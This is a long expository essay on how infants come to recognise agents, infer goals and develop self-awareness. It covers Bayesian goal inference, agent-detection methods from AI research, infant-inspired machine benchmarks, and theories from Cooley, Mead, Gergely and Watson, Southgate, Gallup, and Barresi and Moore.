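Efficiency can involve danger as well as distance. *Dangerous Ground* describes experiments in which infants of 12 to 15 months watched an animated character jump over trenches of different depths and always land safely. The infants expected the character to choose the shallower trench, and they inferred that it preferred the goal for which it had jumped the deeper trench. Every jump was physically the same, so the infants must have considered what would have happened if the character had fallen, rather than relying on the form of the movement alone. Ten-month-olds did not succeed consistently.

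### The switched toys

The switched-toy test in the sticky-mittens study goes back to an experiment Amanda Woodward published in 1998. A hand repeatedly reached for one of two toys, such as a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. After the toys switched places, the hand reached either right for the ball (a new path to the old toy) or left for the bear (the old path to a new toy).

Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand took the new toy. Five-month-olds did the same, though less strongly. The pattern did not appear in nine-month-olds who watched a rod about as thick as an arm touch the toy, or in six-month-olds who watched a mechanical claw grasp it. The infants therefore treated a human reach differently from a similar movement by an object.

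The rod and the claw are somewhat hard for a purely behavioural account to explain, since their movements ended at the same toy as the hand's. Infants might recognise hands because they have hands themselves, as Meltzoff would say, or because they have watched many hands. But a rod that moves straight to one toy every time gives little evidence that it would adapt to changes. According to studies that Gandhi and colleagues cite, infants do attribute preferences to a plain box that seems to move by itself, so a human shape isn't essential.

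### Working out a goal from movements

An infant that treats movements as efficient can infer a goal from them by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | movements) ∝ P(movements | goal) × P(goal)

The probability of a goal given the movements is proportional to the probability of the movements given that goal, multiplied by how probable the goal was beforehand. The program in the last section that used itself as a model relied on the same rule. It estimated the probability of the movements from what it would do itself with that goal, whereas an infant using the teleological stance estimates it from the layout of the scene. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed in 2009 that one can infer people's intentions this way by treating them as roughly rational planners.

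Suppose the visitor's hand is between a ball on the left and a bear on the right, and the infant has no idea at first which she wants. A common way to turn efficiency into a probability is

P(movement | goal) ∝ e^(−βc),

where c is the distance that the movement adds to the whole trip and β is how strongly the agent avoids waste. If the hand moves one centimetre left, this adds nothing to a trip to the ball. It adds two centimetres to a trip to the bear, because the hand has to come back. With β at 0.7 per centimetre, the movement is about four times likelier if she wants the ball.

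Each such movement multiplies the odds that she wants the ball by four. After the infant has seen three movements, only three centimetres in total, the odds are 64 to 1, which is a probability of 64/65, or about 0.985.

The same formula applies to the jumping ball. The jump is the shortest route when an obstacle is in the way, but it is an unnecessary detour, and therefore improbable, when there is no obstacle.

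It also shows that those of Woodward's infants who looked longer at the new toy must already have considered objects more likely goals than places. Before the switch, "she wants the ball" and "she wants to reach the left side" predict every reach equally well, so seeing more reaches doesn't change the odds between the two goals.

### Infants who cannot yet reach

Three-month-olds don't seem to have this expectation, since they look about equally long at the two endings in Woodward's test. They also can't pick things up without help, which fits Meltzoff's claim that infants understand an action through having performed it. A 2013 study supports this claim. It found that three-month-olds expected a person to reach efficiently only if the infants had first practised with sticky mittens.

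In the 2019 paper *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, Shari Liu, Neon Brooks and Elizabeth Spelke gave three-month-olds no practice but varied what a person's reach achieved. The infants first watched her reach over a barrier to an object. In the test films nothing was in her way, and she either reached directly or made the same detour as before. When she picked up the object, the infants showed no clear preference. When her touch changed the object, they looked longer at the detour than at the direct reach. This difference disappeared if a small gap in space and time separated the touch from the change, which suggests that it depended on the infants seeing her as the cause.

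*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why three-month-olds fail Woodward's test. Three-month-olds watched a person who kept reaching for the same object wherever it was, or for the same place whatever was there. After either demonstration, the infants expected her to keep pursuing that goal. They did not draw this conclusion from passive movements. In terms of Bayes' rule, the infants began by treating objects and places as about equally likely goals, and then saw reaches that fit only one of them.

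These results count against the claim that an infant must have reached for things before it can see a reach as aimed at something. They don't rule out a role for other first-person experience. A three-month-old has sucked, kicked and perhaps made a mobile move, so it may have learned from its own case that acts have effects. But a "like me" account based on this broader experience no longer matches a particular act the infant has performed to the same act in someone else. That makes it hard to distinguish from the view that infants apply a general idea of efficient causes to whatever they see. The mittens may still help by drawing attention to what reaching can do.

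### Is a goal the better explanation?

Bayes' rule would find a goal even for the motor-driven mobile, so a learner must first decide whether a goal explains the movement at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this decision into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They built on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people explain a thing either by its mechanism or by the beliefs and desires it would have if it were rational, depending on which works better.

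A "device" in their scheme is a rule that gives the next move directly from what the thing meets. An "agent" is a goal together with the moves that best serve it, allowing for some mistakes. If both kinds of explanation are equally likely at the outset, then

P(agent | movements) = P(movements | agent) / [P(movements | agent) + P(movements | device)].

Each term averages over all the agents or devices under consideration. A theory with many possible rules divides its probability among them, so it does well only if the movement follows some rule consistently.

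Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid of corridors with four coloured balloons. A device could react to its last move and to what was directly in front of it, and an agent could have any one of the balloons as its goal. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to a balloon, they were more than 900 to one in favour of an agent. They still favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the route was so hard to explain by reactions alone. The calculation classed a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, even though it looked as if it wanted to avoid walls. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then switched to another was classed as an agent, provided that the calculation allowed for changes of goal.

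This method would classify the mobile above the cot as a device, because it goes round in circles, and the visitor as an agent, after a few reaches around toys. But the answer depends partly on the observer. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe as a device or as an agent. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo could play well by reacting to the board without looking ahead, yet saying that it wants to win is far simpler than listing its millions of connections. Orseau and colleagues accept this and define agency relative to an observer's knowledge and abilities. An infant who could imagine only a few mechanisms would see agents in many places where an engineer would not.

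### Would it act differently?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that the calculation uses only what a thing does, not what it would have done in other circumstances. The method might therefore classify a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe as an agent that wants to stop the water, even though the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They also point out that when a system has only one simple choice to make, the description of its behaviour is already so short that referring to a goal can't shorten it.

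"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its rule for choosing actions if those actions had different effects. In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended three times out of four and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square nine times out of ten. A mouse that goes right gets the cheese 70% of the time, and one that goes left gets it 30% of the time. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. If instead the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, the mouse should step left to end up on the right.

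Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure for finding agents:

1. List the things that can vary, here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese.
2. Change how one of them works, such as the slipperiness of the ice, and give the system time to learn about the change.
3. See whether the rule behind any of the others changes in response.
4. If a rule changes to suit an outcome that it affects, count it as a decision and the outcome as its goal.

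Gergely's experiment is roughly this kind of test, because the experimenters removed the obstacle and the infants looked to see whether the ball would adapt. An infant can run such tests itself by pushing a toy into the path of the visitor's hand. But going round obstacles isn't enough to meet the definition. If a thermostat's heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on, so the thermostat isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Most programs trained by trial and reward aren't agents on their own either, because their rules no longer change once training has ended.

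On this definition the mobile isn't an agent either, although the mobile and its manufacturer together might be. That fits the intuition that somebody meant the mobile to turn, even though nobody steers it. The definition is better than Orseau's at excluding lucky accidents, but it is harder for an infant to use, since an observer usually can't change how the world works and wait for everyone to relearn it. Neither method identifies candidate agents. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system, and Kenton and colleagues assume that someone has already chosen what to measure and how to change it. A method like Demirel's, which groups points by how they move, could supply some candidates.

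### Machines on the infants' tests

Gandhi and colleagues turned several of the infant experiments into a test for programs, using films of simple shapes moving about a grid. After eight films of an agent's behaviour, the program sees possible endings and should find the implausible ones more surprising. The films test whether the program expects agents to prefer particular objects, to differ in their preferences, to settle for another object when the preferred one is out of reach, to fetch a key only when a barrier blocks the goal, and to move efficiently. The deep-learning programs they tested in 2021 failed to reason as infants do. In 2023, Gala Stojnić and colleagues showed such films to 11-month-olds, who expected agents to pursue objects instead of places and to take efficient paths.

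Other programs soon did better. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) reports almost perfect accuracy on most of the tasks with a program that infers both an agent's preferences and how efficient it tends to be. Its designers had built in the idea that agents have goals and plan how to reach them, so its results show how useful the idea is, but not how anyone could learn it. In 2023 Hein and Diepold found that a network for processing video came closer to the infants' expectations than earlier networks, but that it partly exploited quirks of its training films. In 2024 a network by Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling set new records on three of the five groups of tasks.

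No laboratory seems to have published results on this benchmark for the leading general-purpose models of 2026, and the failures of 2021 don't show how these newer models would do. Newer tests examine related abilities. *CoMMET* (2026) tests models that handle both pictures and text on seven kinds of mental state, using stories that unfold over several rounds of conversation. *BabyVision* (2026) has 388 questions on visual skills that children acquire before they can talk. It describes such models as having an "inverted profile of competence" because they lack early skills on which people build later ones. Its questions test vision more than the recognition of agents, and developers have released stronger models since.

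A model can answer questions about a character's beliefs when the story already identifies the characters, but the infants in Gergely's study had only a moving disc to judge from. A fair comparison would show a current model the same film, without labels, and check whether it predicts that the disc will stop jumping once the obstacle is gone.

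## Learning of oneself from other people

An infant that can pick out agents by how they behave could get to know other people before it had any idea of itself, and then learn about itself from how they treat it. They look at it, answer its noises, call it by name and pull a face when it cries. On the view that the infant knows others first, its whole idea of itself comes from them. Most other accounts treat other people only as something for the infant to recognise. Heyes gives them a larger part, as people who copy the infant's face, but even in that account they only teach it which expressions match its own.

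### The looking-glass self

In 1902 the American sociologist Charles Horton Cooley compared other people to mirrors. His "looking-glass self" has three parts: I imagine how I appear to someone, I imagine what she thinks of that appearance, and I feel something such as pride or shame as a result. For example, a boy who has tipped his dinner on the floor imagines how the mess looks to his father and what his father thinks of it, and feels ashamed. His shame depends on what he imagines his father thinks, so he can feel it even if his father is amused.

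The philosopher George Herbert Mead, whose students published his lectures in 1934 as *Mind, Self, and Society*, objected that feelings like these can't explain where the self comes from. He asked how a person can get far enough outside himself to experience himself as an object, the way he experiences a chair or another person. He answered that we adopt the attitudes other people have towards us.

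Mead thought speech makes this possible because a speaker hears her own words much as her listener does. If she shouts "Fire!", the word tends to prompt the same response in her as in her listener. Children then practise taking other people's attitudes. A girl playing shop is the customer one moment and the shopkeeper the next, so she answers herself as someone else would. In an organised game such as baseball, she has to keep every other player's expectations of her in mind at once. Mead called the group's combined attitude the "generalized other".

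Like James, Mead divided the self into an "I" and a "me", but his "me" is the set of other people's attitudes that a person has adopted, and his "I" is the person's response to them. His theory applies to children who can talk and play games, so it explains very little about how a three-month-old infant could become aware of itself.

### "Me" before "I"

The computer scientist Alan Dix (2017), in *I in an other's eye*, gives the idea an evolutionary history. He argues that "me", the self as others see it, came before "I", and that awareness of oneself is a by-product of dealing with other people. His history has four stages:

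1. An animal reacts to the creatures around it, as rabbits in a field watch a walker and then run.
2. A hunter predicts how his prey will react, and moves slowly so as not to frighten it. He needs some model of the animal, but he doesn't have to imagine being one.
3. People begin to predict other people, who are also predicting them.
4. A person takes the model of himself that he attributes to others and begins to use it directly.

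The important step comes between the last two stages. Dix imagines a man with a spear walking up to a seated woman, who reaches for her axe. His obvious response is to raise his spear, but if he can think "she only did that because she takes me to be aggressive", he may lower it and avoid a fight. To think this, he has to represent her idea of what he intends. He then has a model of his own intentions, which in time he can consult without thinking about her.

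Dix prefers this order for two reasons. First, people find their own thinking hard to describe, as researchers discover when they ask experts how they do their jobs, so there is little reason to suppose that self-knowledge comes easily and other knowledge builds on it. Second, each of his stages brings an immediate advantage, whereas a self that appeared on its own would have become useful only much later. He concedes that nobody can prove a history of this kind, because thoughts leave no fossils, and that the evidence from children is consistent with his view but doesn't establish it.

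Dix recommends the same order to robot builders. A robot's drives would probably lie in a neural network that the rest of the robot couldn't read, so he thinks the robot would do better to model people, including their models of it, and find itself in those. Ye's small network had a similar problem, but one extra input greatly reduced it without anyone else's help. Dix's robot could also be wrong about itself. In a stand-off, it might act boldly while its low-level circuits registered fear, and then "believe" that it was bold.

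In *The Origins of Self*, Martin Edwardes (2019) bases his account on gossip, whereas Dix relies on the hunter's guesswork. An animal can keep track of its friends and enemies without representing itself, because every relationship it tracks is with itself. Some primates also keep track of relationships between others, such as that Alf likes Beth, and they don't need to represent themselves for this either. Humans began to tell each other what they had noticed. Sooner or later someone tells Beth, "Alf likes you." To store this with what she knows about everybody else, Beth has to represent herself as one more person.

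Edwardes concludes that the self we are aware of is a model built from other people's descriptions, and that we have no access to whatever lies behind it. He accepts that other species recognise themselves in mirrors, but he knows of no evidence that any of them can imagine how others see them. His account explains how the hub could become a point on the map, but not how Beth knows that the point marked "you" is the hub. Edwardes assumes she can tell that the description is about her.

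### A parent's face

Gergely and Watson (1996), in *The social biofeedback theory of parental affect-mirroring*, propose that infants learn about their own emotions by watching their parents' expressions. Gergely later used the teleological stance to explain the jumping ball, and Watson had previously shown infants live video of their own legs.

In biofeedback training, a machine turns something an adult can barely feel, such as his blood pressure, into a tone or a moving line. By attending to the tone, he gradually becomes aware of the changes themselves. On this theory a parent does the same for an infant:

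1. The infant becomes upset, and its face and voice show it.
2. The parent reflects the emotion in a "marked" form, for instance with an exaggerated sad face that differs from how she looks when she is sad herself.
3. The infant detects the contingency between its own displays and hers.
4. It forms a second representation of the emotion, linked to the state it was already in. With this it can recognise the emotion and attribute it to itself.

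The infant learns from the marking that the sadness isn't the mother's own, and connects it to itself because of the contingency. If she looked truly frightened whenever her baby was frightened, the baby might learn only that both of them were frightened. Gergely and Watson speculate about how unusual styles of mirroring could affect a child's later development. They also think infants learn from marked expressions a more general code, in which an expression can be about something without having its usual consequences.

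This version gives the parent a definite task and relies on an ability that infants seem to have by about three months, when they respond to the mobile on the ribbon. But the rattle is also contingent on the infant, and nobody thinks an infant takes the rattling for one of its own moods. The theory has to explain why a contingent face is different. Perhaps the infant already senses that the face is like its own, but then the correspondence problem returns.

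*Natural Pedagogy and Emotions* notes that the theory also assumes infants at first build their representations mainly from outside stimulation. If a newborn can already feel that hunger differs from fright, its mother only helps it sort and recognise its states and doesn't reveal them. The experiments on touch and limb position can't settle this, because an infant might feel exactly where its arm is and still have only a vague sense of its moods.

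### Reading one's own mind

The psychologist Alison Gopnik argued in 1993 that people know their own minds the same way they know other people's, by applying a theory of how minds work. She relied on evidence that young children misreport their own past beliefs at about the age when they misjudge other people's beliefs. She compared our feeling that we see our own thoughts directly to the experience of a chess master, who seems to see at a glance that a position is weak, although the judgement depends on years of learning.

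The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2009 that we have one system for reading minds, which evolved for use on other people but which we also use on ourselves. In his account, the system receives what we perceive, including our own behaviour, along with our feelings, mental images and inner speech. It has no direct access to our judgements and decisions, so it must infer them.

His evidence includes patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. An experimenter flashed the instruction "Walk!" so that only the right half of one man's brain received it. The man got up, and when the experimenter asked why, he said he was going to get a Coke. The left half of his brain, which controls speech, had not received the instruction. He seems to have interpreted his own behaviour as a stranger might, with no sense that he was guessing.

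Cases like this show that people sometimes interpret themselves without noticing, but not that they always do. A man lying still in the dark knows that he is wondering whether he locked the door, and nobody watching him could tell. Carruthers can reply that the man has evidence no observer has, because he hears the question in his inner speech. This reply makes Carruthers's view hard to refute, since almost any apparently direct knowledge of a thought could count as a quick interpretation of inner words or images.

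Other people also matter less in Gopnik's and Carruthers's accounts than in Mead's. Mead held that a child learns what it is from the attitudes others take towards it. Gopnik and Carruthers deny that we know ourselves first by some private route, but their arguments don't require that we learn about ourselves from others. An agent of the kind Carruthers describes might interpret itself quite well even if nobody had ever expressed an opinion about it.

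### Attention to others without a competing self

Infants sometimes look where a person who is mistaken about an object's location should search for it, yet children usually can't say where she will search until they are about four. The infants' success is odd because taking her point of view seems to require holding back one's own, and infants are very bad at holding anything back. Victoria Southgate (2020), in *Are infants altercentric?*, suggests that infants don't yet have a point of view of their own to hold back.

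Southgate's hypothesis is that infants preferentially remember whatever other people attend to, and that they do not yet have a representation of themselves that would give them a competing version of events. If a parent moves the rattle from the cot to the drawer while the visitor is out, an older child mainly remembers seeing it go into the drawer. A young infant may give more weight to the rattle in the cot, because somebody else was attending to it there. In the second year children become aware of themselves, their own perspective begins to compete with other people's, and they become egocentric. By about four they can keep track of both perspectives.

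*How do young children read minds?*, an article about her project from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, explains why she thinks such a bias would be useful. Infants can hardly move about and spend most of their time watching others, so what others attend to is a good guide to what is worth learning. *An evolutionary perspective on altercentrism* (Burkart and Southgate, 2025) extends the question from infancy to the evolution of the species, as Dix did with his hunters.

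The philosopher Julia Wolf (2024), in *Self-Other Perspective Taking and the Development of Perspective Understanding*, agrees that infants needn't begin with their own perspective but thinks Southgate goes too far. She points to an experiment in which children of about three gave the wrong answer when asked where someone would look for an object, even though they looked at the right place themselves. If a child's stage of development determined which perspective they used, the same child should have got both right or both wrong. Wolf proposes that children can represent either perspective and that the situation determines which one they use. *Vicarious representation* also looks for an alternative to the views that the self comes first or that the other does.

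Researchers have tested the hypothesis on infants' memory, for example in *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, but Wolf finds the evidence so far limited and mixed. Even strong evidence would concern only the order of events, because an infant could start by favouring other people's attention and later become aware of itself for different reasons, such as learning to walk and handle things. Southgate's theory is also compatible with a minimal self, because an infant can feel which arm is its own without remembering events from its own point of view.

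### Chimpanzees that grew up alone

If people or apes get their idea of themselves from others, a person or ape that grew up alone should lack it. In *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977), the psychologist Gordon Gallup reviews his experiments on whether chimpanzees recognize themselves. He first kept wild-born chimpanzees in separate cages, each with a full-length mirror, for ten days. They began by bobbing at the reflection and threatening it, as they would a stranger. After two or three days they were using the mirror to pick food from between their teeth and to groom parts of their bodies that they couldn't otherwise see.

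Gallup then anaesthetised the chimpanzees and painted one eyebrow ridge and the opposite ear with a red dye that they could neither smell nor feel. When he put the mirror back, they touched the marks more than 25 times as often as they had without it. Other chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror ignored their marks and treated the reflection as another animal, so the first group must have learned that the reflection was their own during their ten days with the mirror.

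In 1971 Gallup and three colleagues compared wild-born chimpanzees with chimpanzees that had grown up in isolation. Only the wild-born animals came to recognise themselves, though each group contained only a few animals. In related work, the same researchers found that isolated chimpanzees began to show signs of self-recognition after living with others for a time. Gallup takes the effect of early social experience as evidence that a concept of oneself develops through social life.

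However, chimpanzees that grow up alone are often fearful, rock back and forth and explore little, and any of these problems could stop them from learning what a mirror does. Living with others might then help by making them calmer and more curious. Isolated chimpanzees have also had little chance to learn what a chimpanzee's face looks like, so company may matter because it lets them see others, whereas Mead's theory requires that they learn how others respond to them. Researchers could test whether isolated chimpanzees can use a mirror to find hidden food. If they could, but still took their own reflections for strangers, the damage would be more specific to self-recognition.

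Living with others isn't enough for an animal to recognise itself in a mirror. Macaques live in groups and interact all day, and monkeys can learn to use a mirror to find food. Yet Gallup gave a wild-born crab-eating macaque more than 2,400 hours with a mirror over five months, and it never convincingly recognised itself. Whatever chimpanzees gain from social life must therefore also depend on something macaques lack.

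### Finding someone by touch

Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart published the perceptual crossing experiment in 2009. In it, two people who can't see or hear each other each move a cursor along a line whose ends join up. A person feels a buzz whenever her cursor crosses the other person's cursor, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that copies the other cursor's movements at a constant distance. When the two cursors cross, both people feel a buzz, but when one person crosses the other's shadow, only she feels it. Each presses a button when she thinks she has met the other person.

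Pairs spend most of their time with each other, probably because a person who feels a buzz turns back to check. If she has met the other person, he felt it too and also turns back, so they keep meeting. If she has met his shadow, he carries on and the shadow moves with him. Auvray and her colleagues found that people pressed the button more for each other mainly because they met each other more often. At any single contact they could hardly tell the person from the shadow. Two people can therefore find each other through their joint behaviour before either knows which contacts are with the other person.

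Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, asked what would make simulated agents seek each other out in this game when nobody rewards them for it. They began with curiosity. Each agent learned to predict whether it would feel a crossing at the next step, and its reward depended on its confidence p:

reward = 1 − p if the prediction was right, and pⁿ if it was wrong.

When n makes the second curve steep, an agent gets the most reward by being confident and wrong, like a scientist who overturns a firm prediction. These agents showed no overall preference for each other, because their predictors were imperfect and the agents could also surprise themselves with a fixed object.

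Fernando and colleagues then tried rewards that depend on a two-way exchange. The first rewarded an agent for copying a pattern of contacts and for producing a pattern that then came back to it. The second rewarded an agent when its actions carried information about what it next felt while still, and when what it felt while still carried information about its next actions. The third version kept this second reward but delayed the agents' actions by two steps, so an agent had to anticipate its partner to respond in time. In all three versions, the agents crossed each other more than they crossed the shadows or the fixed objects.

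The agents could also get each other to help with tasks. In one game, only the first agent knew which half of the circle the second should be in, and only the first earned anything when the second went there. The second agent cooperated only when the two-way reward was included, which let the first guide it by making the interaction rewarding.

The simulation is useful mainly because it shows that agents rewarded for interacting don't need to be told which of the things they touch is the other agent. Only a partner seeking the same exchange could keep the reward coming. But the rewards count a contact as the agent's own doing if it was moving and as another's if it was still, and Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have already worked out which observations they cause themselves. The simulation therefore shows how an agent with that much self-awareness might come to seek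 others, but it can't show that the self-awareness came from interacting with them. The original experiment can't show this either, because its participants were adults who already knew who they were.

### Which one is me?

The same difficulty affects the whole view. Suppose there are twins in a cot and their mother frowns. One of them can learn something about itself from the frown only if it can tell which twin she is frowning at and knows that it is that twin. Otherwise it learns only that somebody is in trouble. To take another person's attitude towards me, I must already be able to pick out which thing is me, so it seems I can't have learned to do this that way.

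Defenders can reply that a bodily self is enough. An infant that follows its mother's gaze to where it feels its own body to be can connect her frown with that body without having a concept of a self. Dix borrows a similar observation from the psychologist Michael Tomasello. Infants who have been following an adult's gaze from one object to another find, at around their first birthday, that the adult sometimes looks at them, and they begin to show signs of shyness at about the same time. Dix describes this as knowledge of oneself as a physical thing, which comes before knowledge of one's own mind.

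The philosopher Stephen Langfur, in *Cogitor ergo sum* ("I am thought of, therefore I am"), would start much earlier, because he claims that newborns can already recognise a person as attending. But an infant that knows its mother is attending to something still has to learn that it is the object of her attention. Mead could easily accept this reply, since he distinguished the self from the body and thought a body could behave quite intelligently without a self.

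The reply works, but it gives up part of the original claim. If an infant needs a body of its own before it can use other people's attitudes, it doesn't get its first self from them. In Gergely and Watson's account, the infant likewise has to detect that its mother's face depends on what it does, and this ability is central to the control account. Other people could still teach the infant that the body they smile at and scold belongs to somebody with moods and intentions.

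## Seeing oneself and others as the same kind of thing

Suppose an infant can tell its hand from a rattle, feels where its body is, expects a visitor to go around a toy to reach a blanket, and connects its mother's frown with the body it feels. It might still never have thought of itself as one of the people in the room. To do that, it has to put itself and the visitor in one category, even though it has learned about each in a very different way.

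When the infant wants the rattle, it is aware of the rattle and perhaps of wanting it, but it doesn't see a small person lying on its back and stretching out an arm. It does see the visitor's face and outstretched arm when she wants the rattle, but it can't feel her wanting it. The infant could become very good at getting rattles and predicting visitors without noticing that it has anything in common with them.

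Acting well doesn't require the infant to think about itself either. If the rattle is on its left, it reaches left, although the same rattle may be on the visitor's right. The philosopher Pacherie (2006) distinguishes self-relativity from self-reference, and the information that guides this reach is relative to the infant but doesn't refer to the infant. Similarly, a photograph depends on where the camera stood but doesn't show the camera.

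### Two halves of one activity

The psychologists John Barresi and Chris Moore built a theory on this difference in *Intentional relations and social understanding* (1996). They use the term "intentional relation" for any activity that an agent directs at an object, real or imagined. Looking at a dog, wanting a biscuit and being afraid of a ghost all count, so the term covers more than doing things on purpose. Every intentional relation consists of an agent, an object and a link between them. The link may involve knowing (as in seeing or believing), striving (as in wanting or trying) or feeling (as in loving or fearing).

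In *The Role of Second-Person Information in the Development of Social Understanding*, Moore and Barresi (2017) use the term "first-person information" for what an agent knows of its own activity. Someone reaching for a cookie is aware of the cookie and perhaps of her desire, but not of herself as the one who desires it. Third-person information is what an observer has about someone else's activity. If you watch a woman turn her head and gaze into the distance, you see her and the turn, but you have to look the same way to find out what has caught her attention.

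| Part of the activity | The infant wants the rattle | The visitor wants the rattle |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Hardly noticed | In plain view |
| Link | Felt as wanting | Seen as turning and reaching |
| Object | In plain view | Has to be worked out |

This is a problem for both simpler ways of understanding other people. An infant that starts from its own case has little idea of itself as an agent to project onto others, and one that only watches how others behave has no reason to connect their behaviour with its own. Moore and Barresi think virtually all social animals could manage without making this connection. A dog can back away when another dog growls, and growl when it is angry itself, without any idea that it is doing the same sort of thing the other dog did.

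### Looking at the same cat

Barresi and Moore proposed that infants have a mechanism for joining the two kinds of information, which they called the intentional schema. It works when the infant and someone else are doing the same thing to the same object. Suppose a mother notices a cat at the window:

1. The infant sees her turn her head, which is third-person information about an agent and an act.
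2. It follows her gaze and sees the cat, which is first-person information about an object.
3. The two kinds of information arrive together, and they fit, because both of them are looking at the cat.
4. The infant forms one representation of looking, which includes how looking appears from outside and what it is like to do it.
5. Since this representation describes an agent looking at an object, it can apply to either of them.

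Imitation can do the same for striving, because the infant sees an adult work a toy and then works the toy itself. For feeling, Moore and Barresi give the example of infants who become frightened of something unfamiliar when they see that their mother is frightened of it. In each case, the infant's state must match the adult's. If the infant were looking at its rattle while its mother looked at the cat, joining its own experience to the sight of her looking would teach it the wrong thing about what she saw.

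Early critics such as the psychologist Vasudevi Reddy objected that this account has infants learning about people by watching them, when they actually learn by interacting with them. Moore and Barresi later accepted part of this objection, and now list five forms of "second-person" information, which arise only when people interact. The other person's behaviour is aimed at the infant, comes after the infant's own behaviour, and is relevant to it. Each also stirs feelings in the other, and sometimes both attend to the same object.

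In Moore and Barresi's account, the first four keep the infant interested in other people for its first six months or so, but don't give it an idea that applies to both itself and them. They mention an experiment in which young infants became distressed when a recording of their mother replaced a live video of her. The infants evidently noticed something wrong with the exchange, but they could have noticed that her timing was off without thinking of her as someone like themselves. Moore and Barresi also doubt that an infant first discovers itself in other people's attention. When someone looks at the infant, it mainly gets information about that person, which needn't include what the person is looking at.

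At about four months, infants can hold up their heads and reach for things, and they become so interested in objects that they spend considerably less time face to face with people. At first they keep their interest in objects separate from their interest in people. An infant takes a toy from its mother, mouths it, bangs it and drops it, but doesn't offer it back. Over the following weeks it begins to push the toy towards her and then look up at her face, as if to see what she will do. From then on, the infant and its mother can share an interest in an object, and the schema can be applied to that shared interest.

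Moore and Barresi think that the infant starts with an undivided "we" and doesn't at first see two separate people sharing an interest. It can tell whether its own activity matches its mother's, but not yet that two independent agents are each doing something. Mismatches may help it to tell the two apart, for instance when it holds out a toy and she keeps looking at the cat. During the second year it comes to recognise people as selves who sometimes act together and sometimes alone.

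They support this with evidence about how children learn. By the end of their first year, children can pick up a new action from an adult who is playing with them, but they don't readily pick one up from watching two other people until about the middle of the second year. Children who can learn by watching others also tend to recognise themselves in mirrors. We would expect this if both abilities depend on seeing oneself as one person among several. But better memory or attention could also improve both, so the correlation is only modest support.

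### Four levels

The 1996 theory divides social understanding into four levels, according to how fully an animal or child combines the two kinds of information and how much of this it can do in imagination.

| Level | What the learner can do | Who reaches it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use the two kinds of information separately | Most animals | Backing away from a growl |
| 2 | Join them when both are present | Great apes, and children from late in the first year | Looking at a cat with someone else |
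| 3 | Join them when one is present and the other imagined | Great apes, and children in the second year | Seeing a child cry and imagining how it feels |
| 4 | Represent relations to objects that exist only in someone's mind | Humans only, from about four years | Understanding that the visitor thinks the rattle is still in the cot |

The third level matters most for recognising oneself. A child in front of a mirror feels its face from the inside and has to imagine how that face looks from the outside. When it comforts a crying child, it sees the other child from the outside and has to imagine how that child feels. If one ability underlies both, children should begin to recognise themselves and comfort others at about the same age. The levels also fit Gallup's finding that chimpanzees can come to recognise themselves, while his macaque never convincingly did.

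Several commentators were unconvinced by the theory. Premack and Premack (1996), in *Intentional schema will not do the work of a theory of mind*, objected that it can't account for what ten-month-olds already attribute to others. The objection is stronger now that we know three-month-olds can work out from a series of reaches which object a person is after. Third-person information about a reach must therefore include more about the object than the theory suggests. Moore and Barresi concede that first-person and third-person information differ little when the object is nearby. They can still point out that none of these infants has been shown to connect the other person's reaching with its own.

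Barresi and Moore also suggested that autistic people have unusual difficulty understanding others because they don't develop joined representations. Baron-Cohen (1996), in *Can children with autism integrate first and third person representations?*, replied that this was too broad, citing two lines of experiments that pointed to a narrower difficulty with representing mental states. If he is right, a child can join much of what it feels with what it sees and still find beliefs hard to understand, so a single schema probably isn't enough to explain how we understand others.

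Povinelli, Zebouni and Prince (1996) criticised the theory for assuming that children develop abilities in the order their ancestors evolved them. Evolution can add something new early in development as well as at the end. Human infants may therefore share attention in a way that no other ape ever did, and a one-year-old at level 2 may have little in common with a chimpanzee at level 2. This criticism weakens the theory's comparison between species more than its account of children.

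### Identifying with other people

The American psychologist Michael Tomasello put a similar idea at the centre of his explanation of human culture. In *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition* (1999), he argued that human infants "identify" with other people, understanding them as intentional agents like themselves. At eight or nine months, an infant begins to separate what it wants from how it gets it, for example when it pushes a cushion aside to reach a toy. Because it identifies with other people, it soon sees that they too have goals and choose between ways of reaching those goals. The infant can then learn what a tool is for and notice that the people around it have attitudes towards the infant itself.

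Tomasello originally thought that only humans understand others as intentional agents. In *Understanding and sharing intentions*, Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) revised this view because experiments showed that some other primates understand more about what others see and intend than researchers had believed. They argued instead that humans differ in their ability to take part in activities with shared goals, which also requires a motive to share experiences with others.

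The revision matters for self-awareness because it suggests that an animal can read another agent's intentions without seeing itself as the same kind of thing as that agent. A chimpanzee that knows a rival is after a banana can try to get there first without thinking of the rival as like itself. Two people carrying a sofa upstairs, by contrast, have to keep track of both jobs, and if they swap ends, each takes over the other's job. Someone who has done both jobs has good reason to think of them as roles that anyone could fill, including herself.

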